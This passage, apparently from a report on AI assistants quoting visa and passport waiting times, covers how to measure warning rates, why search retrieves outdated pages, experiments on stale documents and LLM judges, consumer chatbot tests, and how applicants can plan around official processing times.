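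A model that cites a page may have read an outdated copy of it. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) found that some search tools give models stored copies of pages. It concluded that an outside observer who doesn't know when the tool fetched a page can't confidently tell a stale answer from one that is wrong for another reason. The tester should therefore save the official page, the cited links and any fetch time the product reports.

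#### How many answers are enough

Suppose a model warns in 120 of 200 independent answers, or 60%. The usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

The margin is about 7 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 53% and 67%. With 50 answers, the margin would be almost 14 points. The formula doesn't work when a model never warns. The highest plausible rate is then roughly 3 divided by the number of answers, or 1.5% for 200 answers.

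"Independent" is the difficult part. Asking the same question again shows how consistent a model is, but ten replies to one question resemble each other and contain less information than replies to ten different questions. The size of the loss depends on the correlation between repeated replies. If that is 0.5, the three designs below, each with 200 answers, have very different margins:

| Design | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin at 60% |
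|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, asked once | 200 | 7 points |
| 100 questions, asked twice | 133 | 8 points |
| 20 questions, asked ten times | 36 | 16 points |

Asking 100 questions twice is a good compromise, because it adds only one percentage point to the margin of error and still reveals inconsistent replies. The questions should cover several authorities and types of document. A hundred questions about visitor visas that differ only in the name of the city may get nearly identical replies, which would make them more like one question asked a hundred times.

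The margin of error is wider for a difference between two rates than for either rate alone. If a model warns in 60% of 200 direct answers and 45% of 200 travel plans, the margin on the 15-point difference is about 10 points, so the difference is probably real. A 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

#### Scoring the replies

Two people should score the replies independently, without knowing which model wrote them or whether the processing time given is correct. A scorer who knows that "8 months" is badly wrong may be harsher on a vague warning beside it. The results should include how often the scorers agreed and the share of replies at each level.

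A language model can do most of the scoring if people check a sample, but its mistakes matter more when warnings are rare. If a scorer wrongly finds a warning in 1 of every 150 replies that lack one, the measured rate hardly changes when 60% of replies contain a warning. When only 0.5% do, more than half of the warnings it reports will be false. The same problem affects most of the abstention rates in CitizenQuery-UK.

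The main result should be the rate of level 2 and level 3 warnings on direct questions, reported beside the rate on the past-date controls. A model that warns on 60% of direct questions and 5% of controls is fairly selective. If it warned on 55% of controls, the 60% would be very little evidence that it warns selectively.

### Do constant warnings get ignored?

Asking models for more warnings could lead people to stop reading them. *ImmigrationQA* labels 47.6% of its training examples as time-sensitive, so an immigration assistant that warned about every such fact would do so in almost half of its answers. Zhang and Choi similarly argued that GPT-4 was less useful because it tended to abstain, particularly since it didn't tell users how often an answer was likely to change.

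Repeated warnings may plausibly lose their effect, but neither Zhang and Choi nor Majithia and colleagues tested how readers respond to them. The objection is most convincing for level 1, because a sentence that appears unchanged under a passport time and a recipe gives the reader no information about either. A level 3 warning gives different information each time, and someone who reads "in December 2023" three years later can see that the time is old without relying on the model's judgment.

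The Open Data Institute takes a stricter view, arguing that when people ask about government services, no advice is better than bad advice. When the authority publishes the current time on a free page, a reader loses little if the model declines to answer. Declining would have served the CIC News writer better than "about 8 months" did, even with the suggestion to check. But an applicant in December 2026 who was given an old US passport time of 6 to 8 weeks, with its date, would still have known to allow weeks rather than days. The old time would also have overestimated the wait, which is the safer error.

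The better choice therefore depends on how fast the processing time changes. Level 3 suits a time that changes by a week or two a year. When a forecast has recently risen by several months at each update, as the Canadian certificate's did in summer 2026, an old number is more likely to mislead than help, so the model should give only the official page.

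## Testing whether web search brings back the current time

Web search can give an assistant today's official waiting time, which is often too recent for a model to have learned in training. The assistant still has to decide to search, word the query, find the official page among older ones, work out how old each page is, pick the right row of a table and tell the user the date. If each step independently went right 95% of the time, all six would go right about 74% of the time (0.95⁶ ≈ 0.74). This only illustrates how small faults add up, because real steps are not independent and a model can recover from a bad result by opening another page.

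The experiments on these steps used other changing facts, taken from Wikipedia articles, medical advice, law and technical standards. They show how search-backed answers go wrong, but not how often answers about visa processing times do.

### Deciding to search and wording the query

The official documentation for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude explains how search is switched on or off, but not whether a particular question will trigger a search. In Pletenev's test, GPT-4o searched mainly on questions whose answers change over time, but newer products may behave differently.

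OpenAI says search is on by default in ChatGPT, but advice to consumers has not always matched this. Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, an article about a September 2025 test by the UK consumer group Which?, says web search options are "often turned off by default". In its comment on that test, OpenAI recommended selecting ChatGPT's search tool. The default may have changed since, or may differ between products, so a tester should record the setting.

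A search can also fail because of its wording. If someone asks about "a visa in Mumbai", a query for "Mumbai visa wait time" may return pages about student or work visas. A model that treats 2023 as the current year, as OLMo 2 did, could search for "US visa wait times 2023" and find wait times from that year. These are inferences, since none of the experiments here varied the query. A tester can check for the problem by specifying the office, visa category and date, and seeing whether the answer changes.

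### Why old pages rank well

"Routine service takes 10 to 13 weeks" and "Routine service takes 4 to 6 weeks" share almost every word, so software that ranks pages by how close their meaning is to the question has little basis for ranking the newer one higher. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) measured this kind of similarity on a common scale where identical statements score 1. Statements that contradicted an earlier fact scored 0.81 on average, and statements that repeated it scored 0.80. The test had only 22 contradictions and Yadav's company makes a competing system, so the exact numbers are weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

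A much larger test had similar results. *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024 and used language models to turn the changes into 96,124 questions, each with a current and an outdated answer. The researchers then built a mock search engine that held old and new versions of the articles. With ordinary ranking, the top five results included a document with the current answer for 87% of questions and one with an outdated answer for 88%.

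The researchers then made the search engine favour newer documents. This reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results to 50%, but it also reduced the share with a current one to 70%. Real search engines use more information than this one did. They also search many different sites, while the old documents in HoH were earlier versions of the same articles.

Favouring the newest page can also produce an outdated answer when that page contains an old number. In mid-October 2026, a search that ranked pages by date would have put GAO's yearly average for Colombia above the newspaper report of Bogotá's much shorter current wait.

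The newspaper report was in Spanish, which may make that mistake more likely. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes an audit that tested six chatbots with questions about news from six regional BBC services, only one of which publishes in English. Nine of the ten websites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English, so someone who asks about Bogotá in Spanish may still get a figure from an English page.

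Searches can also return commercial pages alongside official ones. When Which? asked how to claim a tax refund, ChatGPT and Perplexity both linked to paid refund companies as well as the free government service. In ordinary web searches about US travel visas, Laughlin had seen advertisements for services charging fees more than 400% above the official ones. Those cases concern cost, but a company's page may also repeat a waiting time copied months ago.

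### What one old page does to an answer

When a search returns both old and new pages, the model has to choose between them. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues gave three open models one passage with the current answer and two irrelevant passages, then added one outdated passage. Each passage showed the date it was last changed. The researchers also gave the models the current date and instructed them to prefer the newest information.

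| Model | Correct, no old passage | Correct, one old passage | Wrong, no old passage | Wrong, one old passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93% | 81% | 4% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 69% | 5% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 54% | 4% | 20% |

The models expressed uncertainty in the remaining replies. Irrelevant text lowered accuracy much less. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from two to six reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The order of the passages also mattered, but its effect varied by model. Putting the newest first raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy to 88% and lowered Qwen's to 41%.

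All three models date from 2024. Newer ones probably do better when given a current and an old page together, but they can still answer incorrectly when given only the old page. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases where official guidance or rules had changed in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each question without any document, kept the ones a model answered correctly, and then asked those again with one outdated document.

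In the mildest version, the outdated document carried only a label with its year, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct medical answers while Qwen 2.5 7B lost 37%. When the researchers also told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they knew, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of the 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right. When the open models received an up-to-date document instead, they followed it in 97% to 100% of trials. They did not reliably check whether a document still applied before using it.

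An old page is less likely to replace a correct answer about visa waits than one about medical guidance, because a model seldom knows the current wait. But a model that learned the current passport time of 4 to 6 weeks in training could still find a page from the summer of 2023 and answer "10 to 13 weeks".

#### What stating an expiry date changed

Giving the model the date of a document was not enough. In a further experiment, Ahmed and colleagues showed four models the same old document twice for each of 50 changes, once with a question date before the change and once with a question date after it. A model that handled the dates correctly would switch from the old answer to the new one in all 50 cases. With dates alone, Qwen 2.5 72B switched in 6 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 7.

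The researchers then added a sentence giving the date the old guidance stopped applying. Qwen switched in all 50 cases and Llama in 47. When the date was in a small table instead, both switched in all 50. Smaller versions of the two models improved much less.

The poor result with dates alone is partly understandable, because a document's age doesn't show whether anyone has replaced it. Guidance from 2019 may still apply in 2026. Official tables of waiting times have the same problem, since they can show when the authority last updated them but not when it will next change the figures.

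A dated record can fill that gap for old figures. It shows, for example, that Mumbai's 14-month wait stopped being official on 17 September 2026. For the latest figure, a developer could set a provisional expiry date. The updates in the 2026 Mumbai record came 19 to 42 days apart, so a figure more than 42 days old has probably expired. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on waiting times, but it resembles the date-limited retrieval that helped models apply the right version of German law.

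Ranking newer documents higher helped less. It reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points when the dates were accurate, but by little when dates were missing, and wrong dates could favour the outdated document. Models also sometimes labelled a document as outdated or uncertain and followed it anyway, so asking an assistant whether its source is current is a poor test of whether it used the source properly.

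### Choosing the row and reporting the date

Each short document in those experiments supported one answer, but a visa wait table contains many. After the State Department's update of 24 November 2026, the next available appointment in Mumbai was 9.5 months away for a visitor visa and 2.5 months away for a petition-based work visa. An assistant that finds the current version of the right page can still be wrong by seven months if it reads the wrong column.

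The assistant should then report the date of the update. "As of December 2026" is ambiguous because it could refer to the month of the search or the month of the update. A clear reply would be: "The next available visitor-visa appointment in Mumbai is 9.5 months away, according to the State Department's update of 24 November 2026."

When an answer is wrong, a tester can find the likely cause by taking over the model's steps one at a time. Each row below adds to the help given in the rows above it.

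| What the tester adds | Likely fault if the answer is now correct |
|---|---|
| An instruction to search the web | The assistant had not searched |
| The exact office, visa category and measure | The query was too vague |
| A link to the official page | The search ranked other pages higher |
| The text of the official table, with its update date | The assistant had read an old copy or could not read the table |
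| Only the row and column that answer the question | The assistant had picked the wrong row or column |

The tester should repeat the test several times, each time in a new conversation, because one success may be luck. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and found a handful of clearly inconsistent answers.

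### Using a model to check whether a source is current

A tester with thousands of answers may want a second model, called a *judge*, to check their sources. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested four judges on answers that cited one of 48 internet technical standards after a later standard had replaced it. The judges could see the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement.

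Given a correct record of which standards were still in force, each judge caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the record would have caught all of them. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements, so the record wrongly listed 24 old standards as in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Incomplete record | Incomplete record with a warning |
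|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and the same happened when the researchers deleted a different random half. When warned that the record might omit replacements, three judges recovered most of the catches they had lost, but the warning also brought back false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards still in force, compared with none with the same record and no warning.

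A dated record of visa waits has this kind of gap whenever its owner misses an update. If the Mumbai record stopped at 17 August 2026, a judge relying on it could accept "14 months" in December. The tester should therefore tell the judge when someone last checked the record, and match the numbers with an ordinary lookup. The judge is more useful for deciding which office, visa category and measure an answer refers to. The comparison with visa waits isn't exact, because each judge in the experiment also saw the newer standard, whereas a judge of visa answers may have no newer page to compare.

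### What tests of consumer assistants found

The largest test of finished products concerns news. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. In May and June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, asking each assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists rated 2,709 replies and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, appearing in 31% of replies, while 20% had significant accuracy problems.

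None of those percentages measures how often answers were outdated. EBU describes outdated information as one of the most common accuracy problems, but the 20% also includes invented details and altered quotations, so it is at most a rough upper limit on the share of seriously outdated answers in that test. Many of the questions also had answers that don't change.

In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope, although he had died in April. Copilot gave the date of his death in the same reply. Copilot also told a user that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. According to the German broadcaster DW, an assistant answering its questions named Olaf Scholz as chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over.

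The question most like one about waiting times was "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", because the official number kept changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of replies to it had a significant problem, compared with 9% of replies about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Outdated information probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because 40% of replies to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which is largely a matter of judgement, also had a significant problem.

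In September 2025, Which? tested six AI tools on 40 everyday questions about money, law, health, consumer rights and travel. The tools were ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above some search results. Overviews appeared for only 28 questions, so there were 228 replies in total. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%.

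Those scores combine accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so a score of 64% doesn't mean that 36% of the answers were wrong. The published results don't count errors caused by outdated information. The clearest sign of that problem is an AI Overview about when to book flights, which relied on a three-year-old Reddit thread. The best-known mistake in the test had a different cause. The researchers deliberately put a £25,000 allowance for tax-free savings in the question, and ChatGPT and Copilot accepted it, although the real limit was £20,000.

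Both tests used products that have since changed. The EBU test used GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. By the time Which? published its results, OpenAI's default model was GPT-5, and by July 2026 it was GPT-5.5. Google has also released newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Shah's experiment used. Performance can change quickly. On the BBC's own questions, the share of replies with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

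More recently, Full Fact found in its first report that chatbots still sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

### Checking a cited page

The following example uses the State Department's update of 24 November 2026. On 5 December, a user asks, "How long is the wait for a US tourist visa interview in Mumbai if I apply now?" The assistant searches the web and answers "about 2.5 months", with a link. These are some of the waits in the update, in months:

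| Post | Visitor visa, average wait | Visitor visa, next available | Petition-based work visa, next available |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi | 7.5 | 9 | not recorded |
| Mumbai | 9.5 | 9.5 | 2.5 |
| Hyderabad | not recorded | 10.5 | 6.5 |

1. **Open the cited page** and look for the number. If 2.5 months isn't there, the link doesn't support the answer, but that alone doesn't prove the assistant invented it. The page may have changed since the search tool stored its copy, so an archived version is worth checking.

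2. **Find the date of the official update.** On a news page, this may differ from the date of the article. If the page has no date, the checker should treat the figure as undated, even if the assistant called it current.

3. **Match the office, category and measure.** The user asked about Mumbai, a visitor visa and the wait for a new applicant, so the right figure is the next available appointment: 9.5 months.

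4. **Compare the answer with the dated record.** For Mumbai, 2.5 months matches two entries. It is the work-visa wait in the November update, and it is close to the average visitor-visa wait on 14 January 2026.

The link shows which explanation is more likely. If it leads to the official November table, the assistant probably read the work-visa column, and its figure is correct for that category instead. If it leads to a news article about the January update, the figure is almost 11 months old and applies to people who had already had their interviews. The correct column in that article would have given nearly 7 months, which is still about 2.5 months too short.

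Both answers are seven months too short. A user who got the work-visa figure can ask again and specify the visa category, but one who got the January figure needs a newer page.

5. **Look for a later update** on the State Department's own page. The November figures were 11 days old on 5 December, less than the shortest gap between updates in the 2026 Mumbai record, so they were probably still current. If the official page shows a newer figure, the checker should use that one, save a copy and add a row to the record.

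## Working out when to apply from a quoted time

An applicant needs more than a correct processing time to work out when to apply. They also have to add time for any steps the official figure excludes, count back from the date of travel, and allow for the processing time changing before then.

### What a usable answer contains

A usable answer gives the figure, what it measures, its date, the official page, the steps outside the official clock, and when to check again. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 when to renew a US passport for a trip on 1 June 2027. A poor answer would be: "A passport takes about 6 weeks, so apply by 20 April." The rewrite below, like the poor answer, is an illustration and not the output of a real model:

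> "Routine service takes 4 to 6 weeks, according to the State Department's processing times page on 5 December 2026. That covers only the time your application spends at a passport agency. Mail can take up to 2 weeks each way, so the whole process can take 10 weeks. The latest date to apply is 23 March 2027, which leaves no time to spare. I'd check the page again on the day you apply, and before you pay for travel that you can't cancel."

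The poor answer's 6 weeks is the current official maximum, so a checker who compared only the numbers would pass it. But someone who applied on 20 April could receive the passport on 29 June, four weeks after the flight.

An assistant answering from memory should give the month its figure comes from, as in a level 3 warning, and not the date of the conversation.

For a visa, the answer should also name the consulate. In June 2026, the State Department's *Schedule of Fees for Consular Services* (2026) put the worldwide median wait for a temporary-visa appointment at about 30 days, while some posts had waits of over 12 months.

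### Counting back from the date of travel

The calculation is:

latest date to apply = date of travel − (processing time + mailing + any other steps + margin)

The table applies it to the trip on 1 June 2027, using the longest time in each official range and no margin.

| Routine processing time | Mailing | Total | Latest date to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks (December 2026) | 4 weeks | 10 weeks | 23 March 2027 |
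| 13 weeks (March to September 2023) | 4 weeks | 17 weeks | 2 February 2027 |

Using the shortest current time, 4 weeks, would move the date to 6 April. If an application sent that day took the full 6 weeks and the mail was slow, the document would arrive two weeks late.

An assistant that repeated the 2023 figure would make this traveller apply seven weeks earlier than necessary, which does little harm. For a visitor visa in Mumbai, an outdated figure could make an applicant apply too late. The wait for the next available appointment was 9 months in the update of 27 March 2026, but BAL listed 14 months on 17 August. An applicant who relied on the March figure on 17 August would have expected an interview around 14 May 2027, in time for a trip on 1 June. Based on the August figure, the interview would be around 11 October, five months later.

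Even an interview on 14 May would have left only 18 days for the decision, any further checks and the return of the passport.

### What each mistake costs

If the quoted time is too short, a traveller may miss the whole trip and lose money on flights and hotels they can't cancel. They often discover the real wait too late, when they try to book an interview or when the passport doesn't arrive.

A figure that is too high matters most when time is already short. Suppose the passport applicant asks on 1 March 2027 and the official time is still 4 to 6 weeks. The 2023 figure would put the passport's arrival as late as 28 June, so the applicant may pay for faster service or cancel the trip, even though routine service should deliver it by 10 May.

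In Mumbai, the wait had fallen to 9.5 months by the 24 November update, according to Business Today's *US student visa wait times see sharp decline in Delhi, Mumbai, Chennai*, so the August figure was too high by then. Someone planning to attend a wedding in December 2027 could expect an interview in early September. The August figure would put the interview in January 2028, after the wedding, so the guest might never apply.

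It is hard to say how often people give up. GAO suggests that long interview waits may be contributing to a decline in tourism. Hindustan Times' *US visa waits soar worldwide as consulates lose staff* reports that international travel added $176 billion to the US economy in 2025, $5 billion less than in 2024. But tourism can fall for many reasons, and GAO was writing about waits that were actually long. An outdated quoted time that overstates the wait could also discourage people, but these figures don't measure that effect.

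When the choice is whether to pay for speed, a simple comparison helps. Paying is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing the trip by more than:

price of the faster service ÷ amount the traveller would lose

Expedited passport service with fast return delivery costs an extra $83.36. For someone with $2,000 at stake, it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of missing the trip by more than about 4 percentage points. A service that costs $750 would have to lower that chance by more than 37.5 points. Few people can estimate such chances precisely, but a rough guess is still useful because 4 and 37.5 are so far apart. This calculation doesn't suit a trip for a funeral or a parent's illness, because the loss from missing it isn't properly measured in money.

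Missing the trip is usually worse than applying early, so most people should plan for the longer end of the range and allow some extra time.

### Choosing a margin

The dated record can also be used to set a margin by comparing readings about as far apart in time as the date of the figure and the planned application.

Suppose someone in early December 2026 plans to wait three months before booking a visitor-visa interview in Mumbai. Over periods of about that length in 2026, the next-available figure changed by −4.5, +0.5, +1, +1, +1.5, +3.5 and +6.5 months. A margin of 3.5 months would have been enough in six of the seven cases, and 6.5 months would have been enough in all seven. Adding those margins to the current 9.5 months gives 13 and 16 months.

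Processing times can rise by more than they have recently. In July 2026, the biggest rise between consecutive updates since March had been 2.5 months. Someone who added that to July's figure of 8.5 months would have allowed 11 months, but the August figure was 14.

Booking a visa interview at once is better than adding a large margin to the quoted time. A later rise in the forecast doesn't affect a booked date, and the applicant can still move to an earlier slot if one appears. But a backlog that builds up after a passport application arrives can still delay it.

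The largest recent rise in US passport processing times came in early 2023, when the upper end of the routine range grew by 4 weeks. Adding 4 weeks to the current total moves the latest application date for the June trip from 23 March to 23 February. Travellers who want to allow for a repeat of the pandemic backlog need more time. Afar reports that at its height, people were told to expect to wait 12 to 18 weeks for their documents. The latest application date is 26 January 2027 if the 18 weeks included mailing, and 29 December 2026 if they didn't.

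Seasonal demand is another reason to apply early. The U.S. State Department is busiest between late winter and summer and recommends applying between October and December. A traveller who reads "4 to 6 weeks" in December and waits until 23 March is relying on a time published in the quiet season during the busy one. Someone who already knows about the June trip could apply in December.

Published times may also lag behind actual ones. When the State Department lowered its routine time from 6–8 weeks, it said it had been issuing passports well within that time for months. If published times are also slow to rise, the official figure will be too low at the start of a backlog, when applicants most need to allow extra time.

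#### Suspensions and changed rules

Adding a margin to a quoted time doesn't help when the service has stopped. Abraham reports in *US visa interviews disrupted worldwide for consular officer training* that the State Department paused visa interviews worldwide in August 2026 to train consular officers. The department did not say when regular interviews would resume, so applicants couldn't tell how much extra time to allow. The Points Guy, a travel site, warns that a long government shutdown could eventually slow passport processing too.

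Past variation in a waiting time also does not predict changes in the rules. When the interview waiver rules changed on 1 October 2025, some people who had expected to renew a visa without an interview had to wait the full time for an appointment. A passport that is valid on the day of travel can also be refused, because some countries require six months of remaining validity. A traveller whose passport expires in August 2027 may therefore have to renew it before a trip that June, and an answer about processing times alone would not mention this.

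For these risks, the useful precautions are a refundable booking, a trip that can move, and another look at the official page.

### Checking again before paying for travel

A plan that is right when someone makes it can be wrong by the time they carry it out. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, October 2026) gives the example of an assistant that picks a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces repairs that will cut off power to the restaurant's district that evening. The dinner fails even though the assistant's information was correct when it picked the restaurant.

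The paper describes a decision using six points in time. The second column below applies them to a traveller who has decided to include the 4-week margin.

| Point in time | Passport example |
|---|---|
| Someone writes the evidence | The State Department posts "4 to 6 weeks" |
| Someone last verifies it | 5 December 2026: the traveller reads the page |
| Decision | 5 December: the traveller plans to apply on 23 February |
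| Last chance to revise | 1 February 2027: payment for the flight is due |
| Action | 23 February: the traveller applies |
| Outcome | The passport arrives, in time or late |

The time from verification to decision is the *freshness gap*, which is zero here. From decision to action is the *execution gap*, which is 80 days. Web search can shorten only the first. If a fact changes at a constant average rate, then:

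chance that the fact still holds at the time of action ≤ e^(−rate of change × execution gap)

If a visa wait has an even chance of staying the same for a month, it has at most a one-in-eight chance of staying the same for three months (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), even if the applicant checked it on the day of the decision. The formula is only a rough guide for official waiting times, because they stay fixed between updates. Merimi and colleagues acknowledge that real facts often change in bursts.

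They tested the idea on five models, using fictional decisions and made-up news. Models that received no news after deciding were right in 36% to 50% of cases, depending on the set of decisions. Those were exactly the shares of decisions that later events left unchanged. This follows from the design, since a model given no new information has no basis for changing its decision.

In one set of 128 decisions, models that received news requiring a change made the change at least 90% of the time, so the main difficulty was getting the right news to them. Some also abandoned good plans when the news was related but didn't affect the choice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept all 64 of the decisions that should have stood, while Qwen3-235B kept 41% and Ministral 8B kept 19%. The two weaker models dropped every plan when a disruption was due to end before the activity began. A similar mistake would be to postpone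 a February passport application because an agency will close for a week in January.

For this traveller, the most important time to check is just before paying on 1 February. If the official time has returned to 10 to 13 weeks, the last day to apply is 2 February. The traveller can apply at once, pay for expedited service or choose a later flight. A day after paying, the same information would be much less useful. Waiting until the passport arrives to pay removes the risk, although the fare may rise.

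Merimi and colleagues also had a model list, when it made each decision, the events that would change it. The system found 92% of the important news items when it matched news against these lists, compared with 62% when it used only the text of the decision. A traveller can make a similar list on paper. For a visa, it might include a new waiting time, a suspension at the consulate, a change in who needs an interview and the closing date of any paid fast route. The experiment used invented news with clear labels, so the percentages may not hold for real news, but the list takes little time to make.

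### Faster routes in late 2026

For the 1 June trip, the faster passport services allow these later dates, again with the longest official time, slow mail and no margin:

| Service | Processing time | When to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 4–6 weeks | By 23 March |
| Expedited | 2–3 weeks | By 13 April |
| Expedited, with 1–3 day return delivery | 2–3 weeks | By 24 April |
| Urgent appointment at a passport agency | Sometimes the same day | Appointment from 18 May |

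The faster return delivery costs $23.36, according to the State Department's *Get Your Passport Fast*. A traveller who also needs a foreign visa can have the urgent appointment from 4 May, because the limit is then 28 days before departure instead of 14. People whose close relative abroad has died or is gravely ill can use a separate emergency route.

The same page recommends routine service to anyone travelling more than 6 weeks after applying. This is risky because processing alone can take 6 weeks. The page says mailing adds up to 2 weeks in total, while the department's processing times page allows 2 weeks in each direction. If someone follows the recommendation and leaves 7 weeks after applying, the document could arrive one week too late by the first page's figures and three weeks too late by the second's.

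Relying on an urgent appointment is risky because, El Cronista warns, there may be no free slots. Only 27 passport agencies and centres are open to the public, although Afar lists six more due to open, starting with Kansas City on 14 December 2026.

#### The paid visa appointment pilot

For visitor visas, the State Department is testing a $750 fee for an interview within 10 business days, on top of the usual $185. According to its *Nonimmigrant Visa Expedited Appointment Pilot Program* (2026), applicants first book an ordinary appointment. If the system then shows an expedited slot, they have 10 minutes to pay for it. They can't change the date or get a refund, and each family member pays separately. The fee speeds up the interview and, where available, the return of the passport, but not the decision or any further checks.

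The pilot began in Mexico on 21 July 2026 and expanded on 18 August to Canada, Bogotá, Guatemala City, San José and Tegucigalpa. It doesn't include India (Hindustan Times, *US visa update*, 2026), so the applicant in Mumbai can't use it.

Published end dates for the pilot differ. The State Department's rule and its programme page both give 31 December 2026. BAL's July notice gave the same date, but its August notice gave 1 December, which Financial Express repeated. MIT's *DOS Announces Expedited Tourist Visa Appointment Pilot Program* gives 21 December. An assistant could cite one of these pages accurately and still give the wrong date. Someone in Bogotá who relied on the 1 December date would have ruled out the paid route a month too soon.

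The expedited visa appointment pilot is officially due to end on 31 December, and no extension appears to have been announced by 5 December. In June, *Trump administration will offer expedited visa interviews at select embassies for $750* (Lee, 2026) reported that an extension would depend on demand. But under the department's rule, a decision on the service's future comes only after the pilot has ended and staff have analysed the data. In late November, Legit.ng's *US to End Expedited Visa Appointment Program in December 31 2026* reported that the programme would close on schedule. Anyone planning to apply in January should assume that the option will be gone, and check the programme page before relying on it.

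The applicant in Mumbai can still ask for an earlier interview without paying extra, but consulates grant these requests only for humanitarian reasons or certain kinds of urgent travel. Anyone hoping to move to an earlier ordinary slot should first check the consulate's rules, because some consulates limit how many times an applicant can reschedule.
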